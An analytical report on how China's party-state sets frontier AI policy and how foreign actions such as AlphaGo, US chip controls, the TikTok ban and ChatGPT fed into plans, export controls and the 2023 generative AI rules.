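# China's state priorities in frontier AI and how foreign perceptions shape them

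## How China makes AI policy, and how foreign views reach it

China and the United States are home to the companies that build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence. The Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs (the party-state) have treated AI as a national priority since 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Observers disagree about what the party-state wants from the most capable models. Some think it is racing to build AI that matches people at most mental work, some think it mainly wants to spread useful applications through the economy, and others think it is pursuing both goals. Foreign governments and companies act on these beliefs, and Chinese officials and scholars follow what foreigners say and do. In this report, "feedback" means any change in Chinese policy or policy debate that results.

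A case from the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to establish feedback. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models, on 12 June and lifted the order on 30 June. By 8 July, Reuters had reported similar ideas in Beijing, citing three unnamed sources, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The sources said that over the previous month Ministry of Commerce officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, including some not yet released. Reuters could not establish when the limits would take effect, or whether they would.

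Beijing seems to have been copying Washington, though the evidence is mixed. Two of the sources lend the idea some support, describing the Chinese authorities as deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos, which can exploit software flaws, against China. But in May, before the American order, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts proposed a similar scheme: a simple registration for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on foreign or public release for the most sensitive models. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The first meeting may even have come before the American order, since a month before 8 July is 8 June. Judging whether Beijing followed Washington or was heading there anyway requires knowing who makes such decisions in China, what their documents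 mean and how foreign views reach them.

### The technical vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its abilities are stored in its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The owner can cut off this access at any time, as Anthropic did in June. Other companies publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter such an open-weight model, and the company cannot recall the copies. The Ministry of Commerce's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai covered both kinds. A company can limit overseas access to an API model by turning away foreign customers, but it can do the same for an open-weight model only by not publishing the weights.

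Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training with large amounts of compute requires advanced chips, so these chips have been a main target of American export controls. An export control is a rule that forbids transferring a good or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer needs only API access to do this, so others may be able to reproduce some of a model's abilities even if the company that made it keeps the weights secret.

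### Who decides

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, maps the Chinese bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* Real power lies with the party, led by the Politburo and its small Standing Committee under Xi Jinping. Party commissions connect these leaders to the ministries. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the cyberspace commission, and Ding Xuexiang chairs the science and technology commission. Both men sit on the Standing Committee. The State Council issues the big development plans, including the 2017 plan and AI Plus, the 2025 programme to spread AI through the economy. The leaders set the direction and approve the results, while agencies further down write nearly all of the regulations.

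Of those agencies, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and its content, has written most of the binding rules on AI. After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the leadership apparently told the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across the government, though nobody announced it. A sign of this is that the NDRC signed the 2023 rules for generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment treat the order in which agencies sign a major regulation as a measure of their influence.

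The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is going, and was probably the lead author of the 2017 plan. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and much of the technical work behind the rules. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber weaknesses. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls, but higher-ranking bodies such as the NDRC can step in when a case touches strategic technology or national security, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). NDRC officials attended the talks that Reuters reported. The Asia Society analysis also found no Chinese agency that both specialises in the risks of frontier models and has authority over all the ministries concerned.

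Provinces, cities and companies do much of the rest. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums this up with an official slogan: the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Local governments compete to attract talent and investment, and they often move before Beijing has said in detail what it wants. Liaoning province responded to AI Plus, when it was still little more than a slogan, by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. Company heads keep a low profile, which Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes to experiences such as Alibaba founder Jack Ma's long disappearance from public view after he criticised financial regulators.

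### What the documents bind anyone to do

Foreign commentary often quotes a Chinese speech, a plan and a magazine essay as if they carried equal weight. They don't.

| Document | Who issues it | What it binds anyone to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's speech | Xi or another senior leader | Gives officials a direction; puts no specific duty on companies |
| Decision of a party plenum | The party's Central Committee | Sets tasks for party and state for about five years; agencies must still write the rules |
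| Five-year plan | The National People's Congress, China's legislature, passes it | Fixes government priorities and signals them to business |
| State Council opinion or plan | The State Council | Directs ministries and local governments; not formally a law, though officials treat it much like one |
| Departmental rule | The CAC or another agency, often with co-signers | Binds companies directly |
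| Technical standard | Standards bodies, such as the CAC-linked committee TC260 | Binds in practice when a regulator tests against it |
| Draft for comment | The agency that wrote it | Nothing yet; shows what that agency wants |
| Essay in a party newspaper or journal | Editors, officials or scholars | Nothing; may prepare the ground for a policy or defend one already in place |

Five-year plans attract the most foreign attention, but they are quite loose. The Chinese government's *Outline of the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021-2025)* (2021) opens by stating that it aims to clarify the state's strategic intentions and guide "market participants". The translators' note to CSET's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021) points out that the plan has few numerical targets for such a long list of priorities. Including a technology in a plan helps agencies and firms argue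 for money, but it doesn't set how much should be spent.

Standards rank far lower but can constrain companies much more, because of the filing process. A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must register it with the CAC after a security assessment. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) describes how regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model, so in practice registration works more like a licence. A draft standard of October 2023 set out what would satisfy them, including acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts on subjects such as ideology and politics.

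Wording also carries more weight when it moves from a weak document to a strong one. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry published advisory ethical norms for AI, including a call to keep AI always under human control. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found nearly the same words two years later in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi himself introduced, putting the top leadership behind them.

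Newspaper essays are harder to use because some come before a policy and others justify a decision already made, and a reader at the time can't always tell which kind they are reading. In September 2017 the website of the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, ran three attacks on recommendation algorithms in three days. Regulators summoned managers of the news app Toutiao that December, and a binding rule followed in 2021.

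### Two expressions that translate badly

The Chinese word anquan means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually means preventing a system from causing a disaster or escaping human control, while security usually means guarding against hackers or spies. Chinese officials use anquan for all of this, and for keeping politically forbidden content off the internet. For years party leaders spoke of making AI anquan, reliable and controllable. Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control, not the technical safety of the systems.

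Sheehan reads the July 2024 party plenum differently. Its decision called for a system to oversee AI anquan ("safety" or "security") in a passage that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards. The content of generative AI comes up in a different section. Sheehan infers that the leaders had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, though he notes that they didn't specify which ones.

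The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, is more sceptical, citing CAC standards from March 2025. These require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" head the list. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a much-praised industry pledge on AI safety the previous December had contributed to the standards. This is good evidence of what companies had to do to win approval in 2025 but weaker evidence of what the leadership fears, and the two readings can both be right. According to Sheehan, by 2026 the CAC and its subordinate bodies had spent about two years extending their work to AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of human control, while keeping the political tests.

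The other troublesome expression is tongyong rengong zhineng, the Chinese for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In English, AGI usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it.) But tongyong is an everyday adjective for things of general use, so the Chinese phrase can also mean merely general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that drafts letters and writes code, rather than software that only recognises faces. Engineers also use tongyong in their ordinary term for a general-purpose large model.

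Translating the phrase as "AGI" may therefore make support for better chatbots look like a bid for human-level machines, while "general-purpose AI" may hide such a bid. Context sometimes makes the meaning clear. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has lectured the Politburo on AI, clearly meant more than chatbots when he co-wrote a 2021 paper about a system that improves itself until it far surpasses human thinking. But when a plan only lists the phrase among other technologies, the context doesn't help, and analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the same line.

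### How foreign views arrive

Despite the rivalry with the United States, China's policy community "has no issue learning from and adapting" American ideas, according to Sheehan (2026) in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. These ideas can easily enter while rules are being drafted. The CAC has plenty of power but few specialists in the law and technology of AI, so it consults outsiders, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation, and asks some of them to write parts of the text. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus and to other ministries, is opened for public comment, and returns to the ministries.

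Foreign laws serve as examples for Chinese policymakers. While the CAC was preparing its rule on recommendation algorithms, one of the experts it consulted pointed to a directory in which New York City lists the algorithms its agencies use. Foreign restrictions affect policy more directly, since they change what Chinese companies can buy, and officials have to respond whether or not they care about foreign opinion. Officials respond to the effects they expect as much as to those that occur. When Washington restricted chip sales in October 2022, the measure looked like a possible threat to the existence of Chinese AI development. The Carnegie analysts consider its impact modest, because of Chinese stockpiles and new chips that the American firm Nvidia designed to comply with the limits, but officials in Beijing could not have known that when they began to rethink policy.

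Foreign news and research reach China easily. Nearly every early article on deepfakes (realistic fake images or sound made with AI) in the Chinese state press cited American work, starting in August 2018 with a report on a US military research project to detect them. Scholars then bring such material to government. Academics fill China's advisory bodies, and senior scientists often have more say in policy than their American counterparts. Beijing consults both Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who chaired the science ministry's expert committee. In 2023 both signed a paper with the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of human extinction, an argument foreign colleagues had made for years.

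Companies bring in foreign material when it suits them. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the owner of WeChat, published a report that surveyed American and European bills on deepfakes, warned against hasty regulation and proposed a friendlier name for the technology, "deep synthesis". The term had never appeared in the Chinese state press before then. In January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of a draft regulation. The CAC also adopted the report's broad definition, so the draft covered far more than face-swapping, which Tencent may have regretted.

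Meetings with foreigners have helped to create at least one Chinese institution. In 2024 the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, and Sheehan reports that foreign contacts told the Chinese side it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who already worried about safety pushed for one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The result, in February 2025, was the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing organisations with no clear powers of its own. Chinese politics shaped its form, which was hardly what the foreigners had in mind.

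Foreign attention can also raise a company's standing at home. DeepSeek was a little-known start-up until its R1 model drew worldwide notice in January 2025. Afterwards the leadership invited AI entrepreneurs to high-level meetings, state enterprises and local governments hurried to use DeepSeek's models, and provincial authorities reportedly began to screen its investors. R1 was also a good model, so it is hard to tell how much of this response was due to the foreign attention. Foreign views can also do harm. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American talk of a race distorts the debate over AI governance in both countries, and Sheehan makes the related point that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it has none.

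### Telling feedback from coincidence

Evidence that a foreign belief or action changed Chinese policy can come from the policy's timing, borrowed wording or design, the reasons officials give, and reporting from inside the system. But even with any of this evidence, China's domestic aims might have led to the same policy anyway.

Timing is the easiest evidence of foreign influence to find and the easiest to misread. The CAC and two ministries signed the deep synthesis regulation, which already covered machine-written text, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. If they had signed it two weeks later, observers abroad would probably have seen it as Beijing's response to ChatGPT, though it had been in preparation for years.

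Borrowed wording is better evidence of influence, because an unusual term can be traced to its source. In *Tracing the Roots*, Sheehan follows each term and requirement in a finished regulation back to its first appearance, which is how he got from "deep synthesis" to Tencent. Designs are less distinctive than words. China's registry of algorithms resembles the New York directory, but a Chinese law professor, Liu Deliang, had called for such a registry in 2016, after a student died following a treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The Chinese state also has a long habit of registering things, from building projects to websites, which seems enough to explain why the registry exists. At most, New York may have contributed the short public descriptions of each algorithm, which earlier Chinese registries did not have.

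Officials choose their stated reasons to suit an audience, so those reasons should be treated with caution. When China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, at a British summit in November 2023, it may have shared the fears in the text, but it also had long-standing worries about exclusion from international rule-making, and signing addressed both concerns. When an official account omits foreign influence, that is also weak evidence that there was none. The article that the CAC published with the deep synthesis draft accurately presented the rule as a response to instructions from the party's Central Committee, but it mentioned none of the American research that Chinese journalists had been reading.

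Insiders' testimony can settle questions that the other three kinds of evidence leave open, and it often points to a domestic cause. The rule on recommendation algorithms has an odd article protecting workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the article came from a Chinese magazine's exposé of the dangers facing food-delivery riders, and the public anger that followed in 2020. But such testimony comes from a few people, often unnamed, who may know only the part of the process they worked on.

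The Carnegie analysts offer the most developed domestic explanation. In their account, China's leaders loosen control over AI companies to get growth when they feel technologically weak and the economy is slow, then tighten it when they feel strong. This cycle would account for the crackdown on technology firms after 2020 and the softer line after 2022 without foreign persuasion. But the leaders measure their strength against the United States, so foreign developments still matter, and ChatGPT prompted the shift toward looser control in 2022. For most episodes, it makes sense to ask how much foreign influence added to domestic causes, and whether it changed a policy's content or only its timing.

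Outsiders see little of the debate that precedes a decision. Sheehan calls parts of his own account informed speculation, and he cannot confirm how, or how well, the NDRC coordinates policy. The security services and the military publish less than the CAC does, so any analysis based on documents will tend to overstate the CAC's influence. Censorship also distorts the public record. Wang notes that the authorities have removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools, and others asking whether China is becoming an "AI island". Such arguments are among the most likely to carry foreign influence, and their absence from the Chinese press is weak evidence that nobody in government is making them.

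## 2016 to 2021: AlphaGo, American strategy papers and the 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, China's best player. That July the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, China's first national AI strategy. Many accounts describe AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment", a shock like the one Americans felt when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, and the plan as Beijing's response.

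### The Sputnik story

Accounts differ on which match caused the shock. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's Chinese business, says it was Ke Jie's defeat, while the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says it was Lee Sedol's. The news site Axios (2017) credits the phrase to the *New York Times*. According to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, that newspaper's sources on the plan included two academics who had advised the government on it, so the story may rest partly on insiders' testimony.

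The 2017 match came too late to prompt the plan. The State Council finished the text on 8 July, about six weeks after Ke Jie lost, and a document that needs so many ministries' consent takes much longer to write. The 2016 match is a better candidate, but some planning had begun before it. On the day of AlphaGo's first win, Gao, Zhang and colleagues gathered reactions from scientists at the annual political meetings in Beijing for *围棋人机大战* (2016), a report for the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*. Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told the reporters that the academy was already launching an "AI 2.0" plan to seize the technological high ground. The draft five-year plan before the legislature that week already included a commitment to promote commercial uses of AI. Several scientists played the result down, though one thought the match might act as a detonator for the field.

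Two months later the government issued a three-year plan for AI. CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, opens by presenting the plan as a way to carry out Internet Plus, a 2015 State Council policy for spreading the internet through the economy. The Chinese text, *“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*, sets a 2018 target of an AI market on the order of 100 billion yuan and provides for new computing clusters for very large-scale deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo. A policy proposal in a Chinese science journal, *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016), opens with Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo but bases its case on two existing policies, Internet Plus and Made in China 2025, the state programme for upgrading manufacturing.

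It may also have helped them get senior leaders to listen. In May 2016, AI was part of internet policy, with plans running to 2018. Fourteen months later, it had its own State Council plan, running to 2030. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, date the top leadership's close attention to AI from 2017. AlphaGo is a plausible reason for AI's higher priority, but the plan doesn't mention it. Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, explained the plan in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) and traced the new generation of AI to the internet, big data, supercomputers and neuroscience.

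### American reports and Chinese engineers

In late 2016 the Obama administration published three reports on AI, covering government policy, research and the effects on jobs. An American article, *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), treats China's 2017 plan as an imitation of them. The American research strategy had seven headings: long-term research, collaboration between people and machines, ethics and law, safety and security, shared data, standards, and the workforce. The Chinese plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), has a passage on each. But a committee writing an AI strategy in any country would probably choose much the same headings, and no Chinese drafter seems to have publicly confirmed the borrowing.

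The plan's research agenda has a clearer domestic source. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) proposed five lines of work: turning big data into knowledge, pooling the intelligence of crowds over the internet, combining text with images and sound, joining human and machine intelligence, and building autonomous machines such as driverless vehicles. All five reappear in the plan. According to CSET, in November 2017 the science ministry announced a 27-member committee, headed by Pan, to advise on carrying out the plan.

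Pan learned from abroad, mainly from companies. He discusses AlphaGo, IBM's Watson and Google's purchase of a tiny neural-network firm, but cites no US government report on AI. He also thought machines were unlikely to surpass human general intelligence within 60 years. If his colleagues shared that view, China's planners were probably not already racing for AGI in 2017.

The American reports probably mattered more as proof that rivals had strategies. The 2017 plan said that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy and that China had to take the initiative, but it didn't name any of those countries. A 2018 lecture to China's legislature listed six, with the United States first (DigiChina, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*).

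In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan, also saw a bureaucratic motive behind it. The Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence, and the plan gave it a new office and tied AI to nearly every other major science programme.

### What the plan contains

The drafters set goals for three dates.

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
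| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws; ability to assess AI security |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws and norms |

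The 2020 goal was a small retreat from the three-year plan of 2016, under which Chinese AI was to be level with the rest of the world by 2018. The 2017 plan openly listed basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips among the areas where China was behind.

Foreign readers focused on the goal for 2030, which DigiChina translated as "the world's primary AI innovation center". China Daily, a state newspaper, used "one of the major" centres in *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà)* (2017). The Chinese adjective, zhuyao, can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to distinguish "the main centre" from "a major centre". The ambition is large either way, since the same sentence puts Chinese AI at a world-leading level, but the wording doesn't require China to be the sole leader.

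The plan's eight priorities in basic theory are Pan's five plus advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. A parallel list of eight technologies includes chips, autonomous vehicles and virtual reality, and ends with natural language processing, the field that later produced chatbots. Human-level AI gets little attention, though one passage sets the goal of hybrid systems, part human and part machine, whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The ambiguous phrase tongyong rengong zhineng, which analysts would argue about years later, appears in a list of research on big data, where the translators wrote "common AI".

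Open source is one of the plan's four basic principles. In 2017 this meant sharing software, hardware designs and data, since publishing the weights of large models was not yet an issue. The plan called for leading companies to build open platforms on which smaller firms could develop products. The reason was industrial, as the plan said Chinese institutions and companies lacked international influence over the tools and supply chains that other developers used. The same principle covers sharing between civilian and military researchers.

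The plan's passages on anquan cover several concerns. The drafters wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and proposed to study its effects on national security and state secrets, test algorithms and products, and punish abuses of data. They told officials to watch employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. They also wanted AI to strengthen the state's own security work through better surveillance, policing and early warning of unrest. The plan briefly mentions loss of control, as "robot alienation", a problem for international study.

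### Who was supposed to carry it out

The plan contains no budget. Officials are to use existing funds and attract private capital through investment funds and partnerships with business. In MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), Sheehan contrasts this with high-speed rail, where the central government spent about $360 billion in a decade and state companies did most of the construction. He calls the AI plan a "wish list". In English, the plan has 530 words on strategic objectives and 6,704 on tasks, some as specific as smart fisheries and parcel sorting.

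The 2017 plan relied on local officials' career incentives. The party promotes them partly on how well they serve national priorities, and the State Council had just made AI one. A mayor could pick something from the plan's list that suited the city, then subsidise it, buy it or offer a site to test it. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved there. A branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras. Sheehan expected tens of billions of dollars of waste and thought that Beijing had accepted this.

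New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* notes that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Ministries added detail later. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) covers an industry ministry plan for 2018 to 2020, with measurable goals. The state did direct some work from the top down, including military projects and the development of Chinese AI chips. The two academics whom DatacenterDynamics mentions also expected a multibillion-dollar national investment programme, so the absence of a sum in the 2017 plan doesn't prove that Beijing meant to spend little.

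This way of working favoured applications, because a mayor can show visitors a driverless bus within a year or two, while basic research may produce nothing during the mayor's term. MacroPolo later mapped local AI projects and found that they focused heavily on applications, although the plan also called for fundamental breakthroughs. Some leaders in Beijing may have wanted China to overtake the United States in basic research, but the incentives they had set up mostly led to cameras, subsidies and industrial parks.

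### How the plan looked from Washington

Axios reported the plan under the headline "China declares AI war with U.S." and expected China to spend far more than America on AI research, though it conceded that comprehensive figures were lacking. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, warned that the Chinese would catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025) opens with this warning and the alarm it caused in America. Schmidt's dates are the same as the plan's, so he was treating Beijing's targets as a forecast. American generals and AI entrepreneurs also cited the plan as evidence that their country was falling behind.

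The plan's translators disagreed about its aims. Rogier Creemers, who wrote the first part of their analysis, thought it wrong to see the plan merely as a bid for world domination, because its drafters were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of health care in an ageing society. Elsa Kania, who wrote the last part, took the competitive aim more seriously and thought China might surpass the United States. The text supports both readings, describing AI as a focus of international competition and, in the next paragraph, as a new engine for a slowing economy.

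American policy hardened, but the plan was only one of the causes. Creemers and colleagues noted that Chinese investment in Silicon Valley start-ups had already set off a debate about stricter screening, and Congress passed a law tightening it in August 2018. In October 2019 Washington restricted sales to several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, citing the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and Schmidt chaired, has a clearer link to the plan. Its final report, in March 2021, urged tighter controls on the machines China needs to make advanced chips.

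The evidence that this hardening changed Chinese thinking is stronger for chips than for AI in general. In April 2018 Washington cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American components. Six weeks later Xi told the country's leading scientists that China could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. He had argued for self-reliance before, and the 2017 plan had already listed chips as a weakness, so the ban probably added urgency to a policy China had already chosen.

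### TikTok and the export catalogue

On 6 August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on American dealings with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to take effect in 45 days. On 14 August he gave the company 90 days to sell TikTok's American business. On 28 August China's commerce and science ministries revised their catalogue of technologies that need an export licence. The additions included "personalised information push services" based on data analysis, a term that covers the recommendation algorithm TikTok uses to choose what each user sees.

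The state news agency promptly published an interview with Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who advised ByteDance to study the new list and consider whether to suspend its talks with buyers. ByteDance promised to comply. An American buyer might still acquire TikTok's brand and users, but would need the Chinese government's permission to acquire the algorithm.

China had domestic reasons to revise the catalogue. The ministries had last done so in 2008, before most of the country's AI industry existed, and they now changed 53 entries, many of them unrelated to TikTok. Even the AI additions included software for marking examination papers. By 2020 Chinese companies also had algorithms that foreigners wanted to buy, partly because of Beijing's years of promoting industrial upgrading. But these reasons do not explain why the list came out during a forced sale, or why state media immediately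 applied it to ByteDance. This is probably the clearest example of feedback between 2016 and 2021, with an American action leading Beijing to use export controls to keep a Chinese algorithm from foreign buyers.

American courts blocked Trump's ban, and President Biden revoked it in June 2021. The Chinese restriction stayed in force, and in 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding much more AI to the same catalogue.

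## 2022 to 2024: Chip controls, ChatGPT and the rules for generative AI

Two American events in the autumn of 2022 changed how Chinese leaders saw their country's position in AI. On 7 October the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to all of China, and on 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT. The controls threatened Chinese laboratories' supply of computing power, and ChatGPT showed that those laboratories were already behind. The CAC, China's internet regulator, then wrote the country's first binding rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images and other content. It published a very strict draft in April 2023 and a much milder final version in July. The American lead was one reason for the change, but Chinese companies, scholars and economic officials also wanted milder rules for their own reasons.

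### The chip controls

Earlier American restrictions had mostly named individual companies, such as ZTE and SenseTime. The October rule covered all of China and applied to advanced chips, the equipment for making them and technical help from Americans. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima, 2025), a Japanese legal study of China's AI rules, quotes the official aim of limiting China's ability to obtain such chips or "further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities" for uses that harm American interests. When Washington tightened the rule a year later, officials mentioned frontier models directly, worried that they would help with missile guidance, battlefield decisions and cyberattacks.

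Training a large model means running thousands of chips together, so the 2022 rule restricted chips that could both calculate and exchange data with other chips quickly. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese buyers, with a slower data connection that kept it within the limits. DeepSeek later used H800s for its V3 and R1 models.

Self-reliance in chips was already official policy, but Chinese laboratories could mostly leave it to others as long as they could order Nvidia's best chips. The October 2022 controls did only modest damage at first, but they forced every laboratory to plan around a shortage by stockpiling, buying weaker chips or using less computing power.

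Chinese researchers also seem to have adapted to the controls. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research then shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models or retraining only a small share of their weights. They also counted how often programmers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around major American policy events. Copies of projects linked to China rose by 0.143 per project per week, against 0.012 for projects linked to the United States. They interpret this as a move towards open models, which no foreign supplier can cut off.

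The study's explanation is plausible, but its evidence for 2022 is weaker than it looks. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the chip controls and gave programmers everywhere a reason to work on cheaper language models, and China's five-year plan had been promoting open source since 2021. The study shows that the two trends moved together, and its pooled figures for several policy events make coincidence less likely, but it can't separate the effect of the controls from that of ChatGPT.

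### ChatGPT and the April draft

OpenAI did not accept users in China, but traders on the shopping site Taobao were soon selling ChatGPT logins. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms, according to Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The following month the search company Baidu presented a rival, Ernie Bot, with recorded sessions instead of a live demonstration. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* calls the debut a flop. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, admitted on stage that the model was not perfect and said the market had demanded it.

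China's leaders were discovering this technological gap while the economy was weak. Growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, among the lowest rates in at least forty years, and protests against Covid lockdowns had broken out that November and December. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Carnegie Endowment analysts identify a technological gap and an economic slump as the two conditions under which China's leaders loosen their control. Because both arrived at once, nobody can say with much confidence what effect either would have had alone.

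The CAC nevertheless responded at first with strict controls. On 11 April 2023 it published draft rules that required everything a model produced to be "true and accurate". A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and it sometimes produces false statements that read well. No developer knew how to prevent this completely, so any company offering a chatbot would have broken the rules almost at once.

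Kawashima thinks the draft was too well prepared to be a panicked reaction to ChatGPT, since it dealt knowledgeably with how developers train models and how human workers label the data. The CAC had signed the deep synthesis regulation days before ChatGPT appeared, but that regulation already looked inadequate, and the draft filled the gap. ChatGPT probably explains why the CAC wanted a new rule so soon. Most of the draft's content reflected the agency's existing approach, and much of it came from earlier rules for online content, including the list of banned subjects, the security assessment and the registration of algorithms.

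### What changed by July

The public could comment on the draft until 10 May. The CAC approved a revised text on 23 May and issued the Interim Measures jointly with six other agencies on 10 July, to take effect on 15 August. The table compares Huang, Toner and colleagues' translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

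| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Research | Research and development mentioned in the scope | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the mainland public |
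| Security assessment and filing | For every service to the public, before launch | For services able to influence public opinion or mobilise society |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension; no fines |
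| Users' identity | Companies must collect real names | Clause deleted |
| Development and security | Support for Chinese innovation; no mention of balancing the two | "Equal emphasis on development and security" |

The new wording on accuracy made the biggest practical difference. The draft made a false answer itself a violation, but the final rules require a company to show that it made a reasonable effort to avoid one.

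It is harder to say how much the research exemption changed the rules. The English translation of the draft applies them both to research and development and to public services. But the Chinese sentence can also mean that they apply only to those who develop or use these products to serve the public. On that reading, the draft never covered laboratories with no public product. The July text made clear that such laboratories are exempt.

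The fines were less important than they might seem, because the maximum, about $14,000, would have been trivial for Baidu, and regulators could still suspend a service. Violators also still faced penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Companies may have gained little from the deletion of the real-name clause either, because the Cybersecurity Law has its own real-name requirement.

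The revision kept almost all of the political controls on content. Providers still had to uphold "core socialist values" and exclude content that incites subversion or separatism. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, also point to tougher inspection powers, which let officials require technical and data support from a company, whereas the draft had mostly required descriptions.

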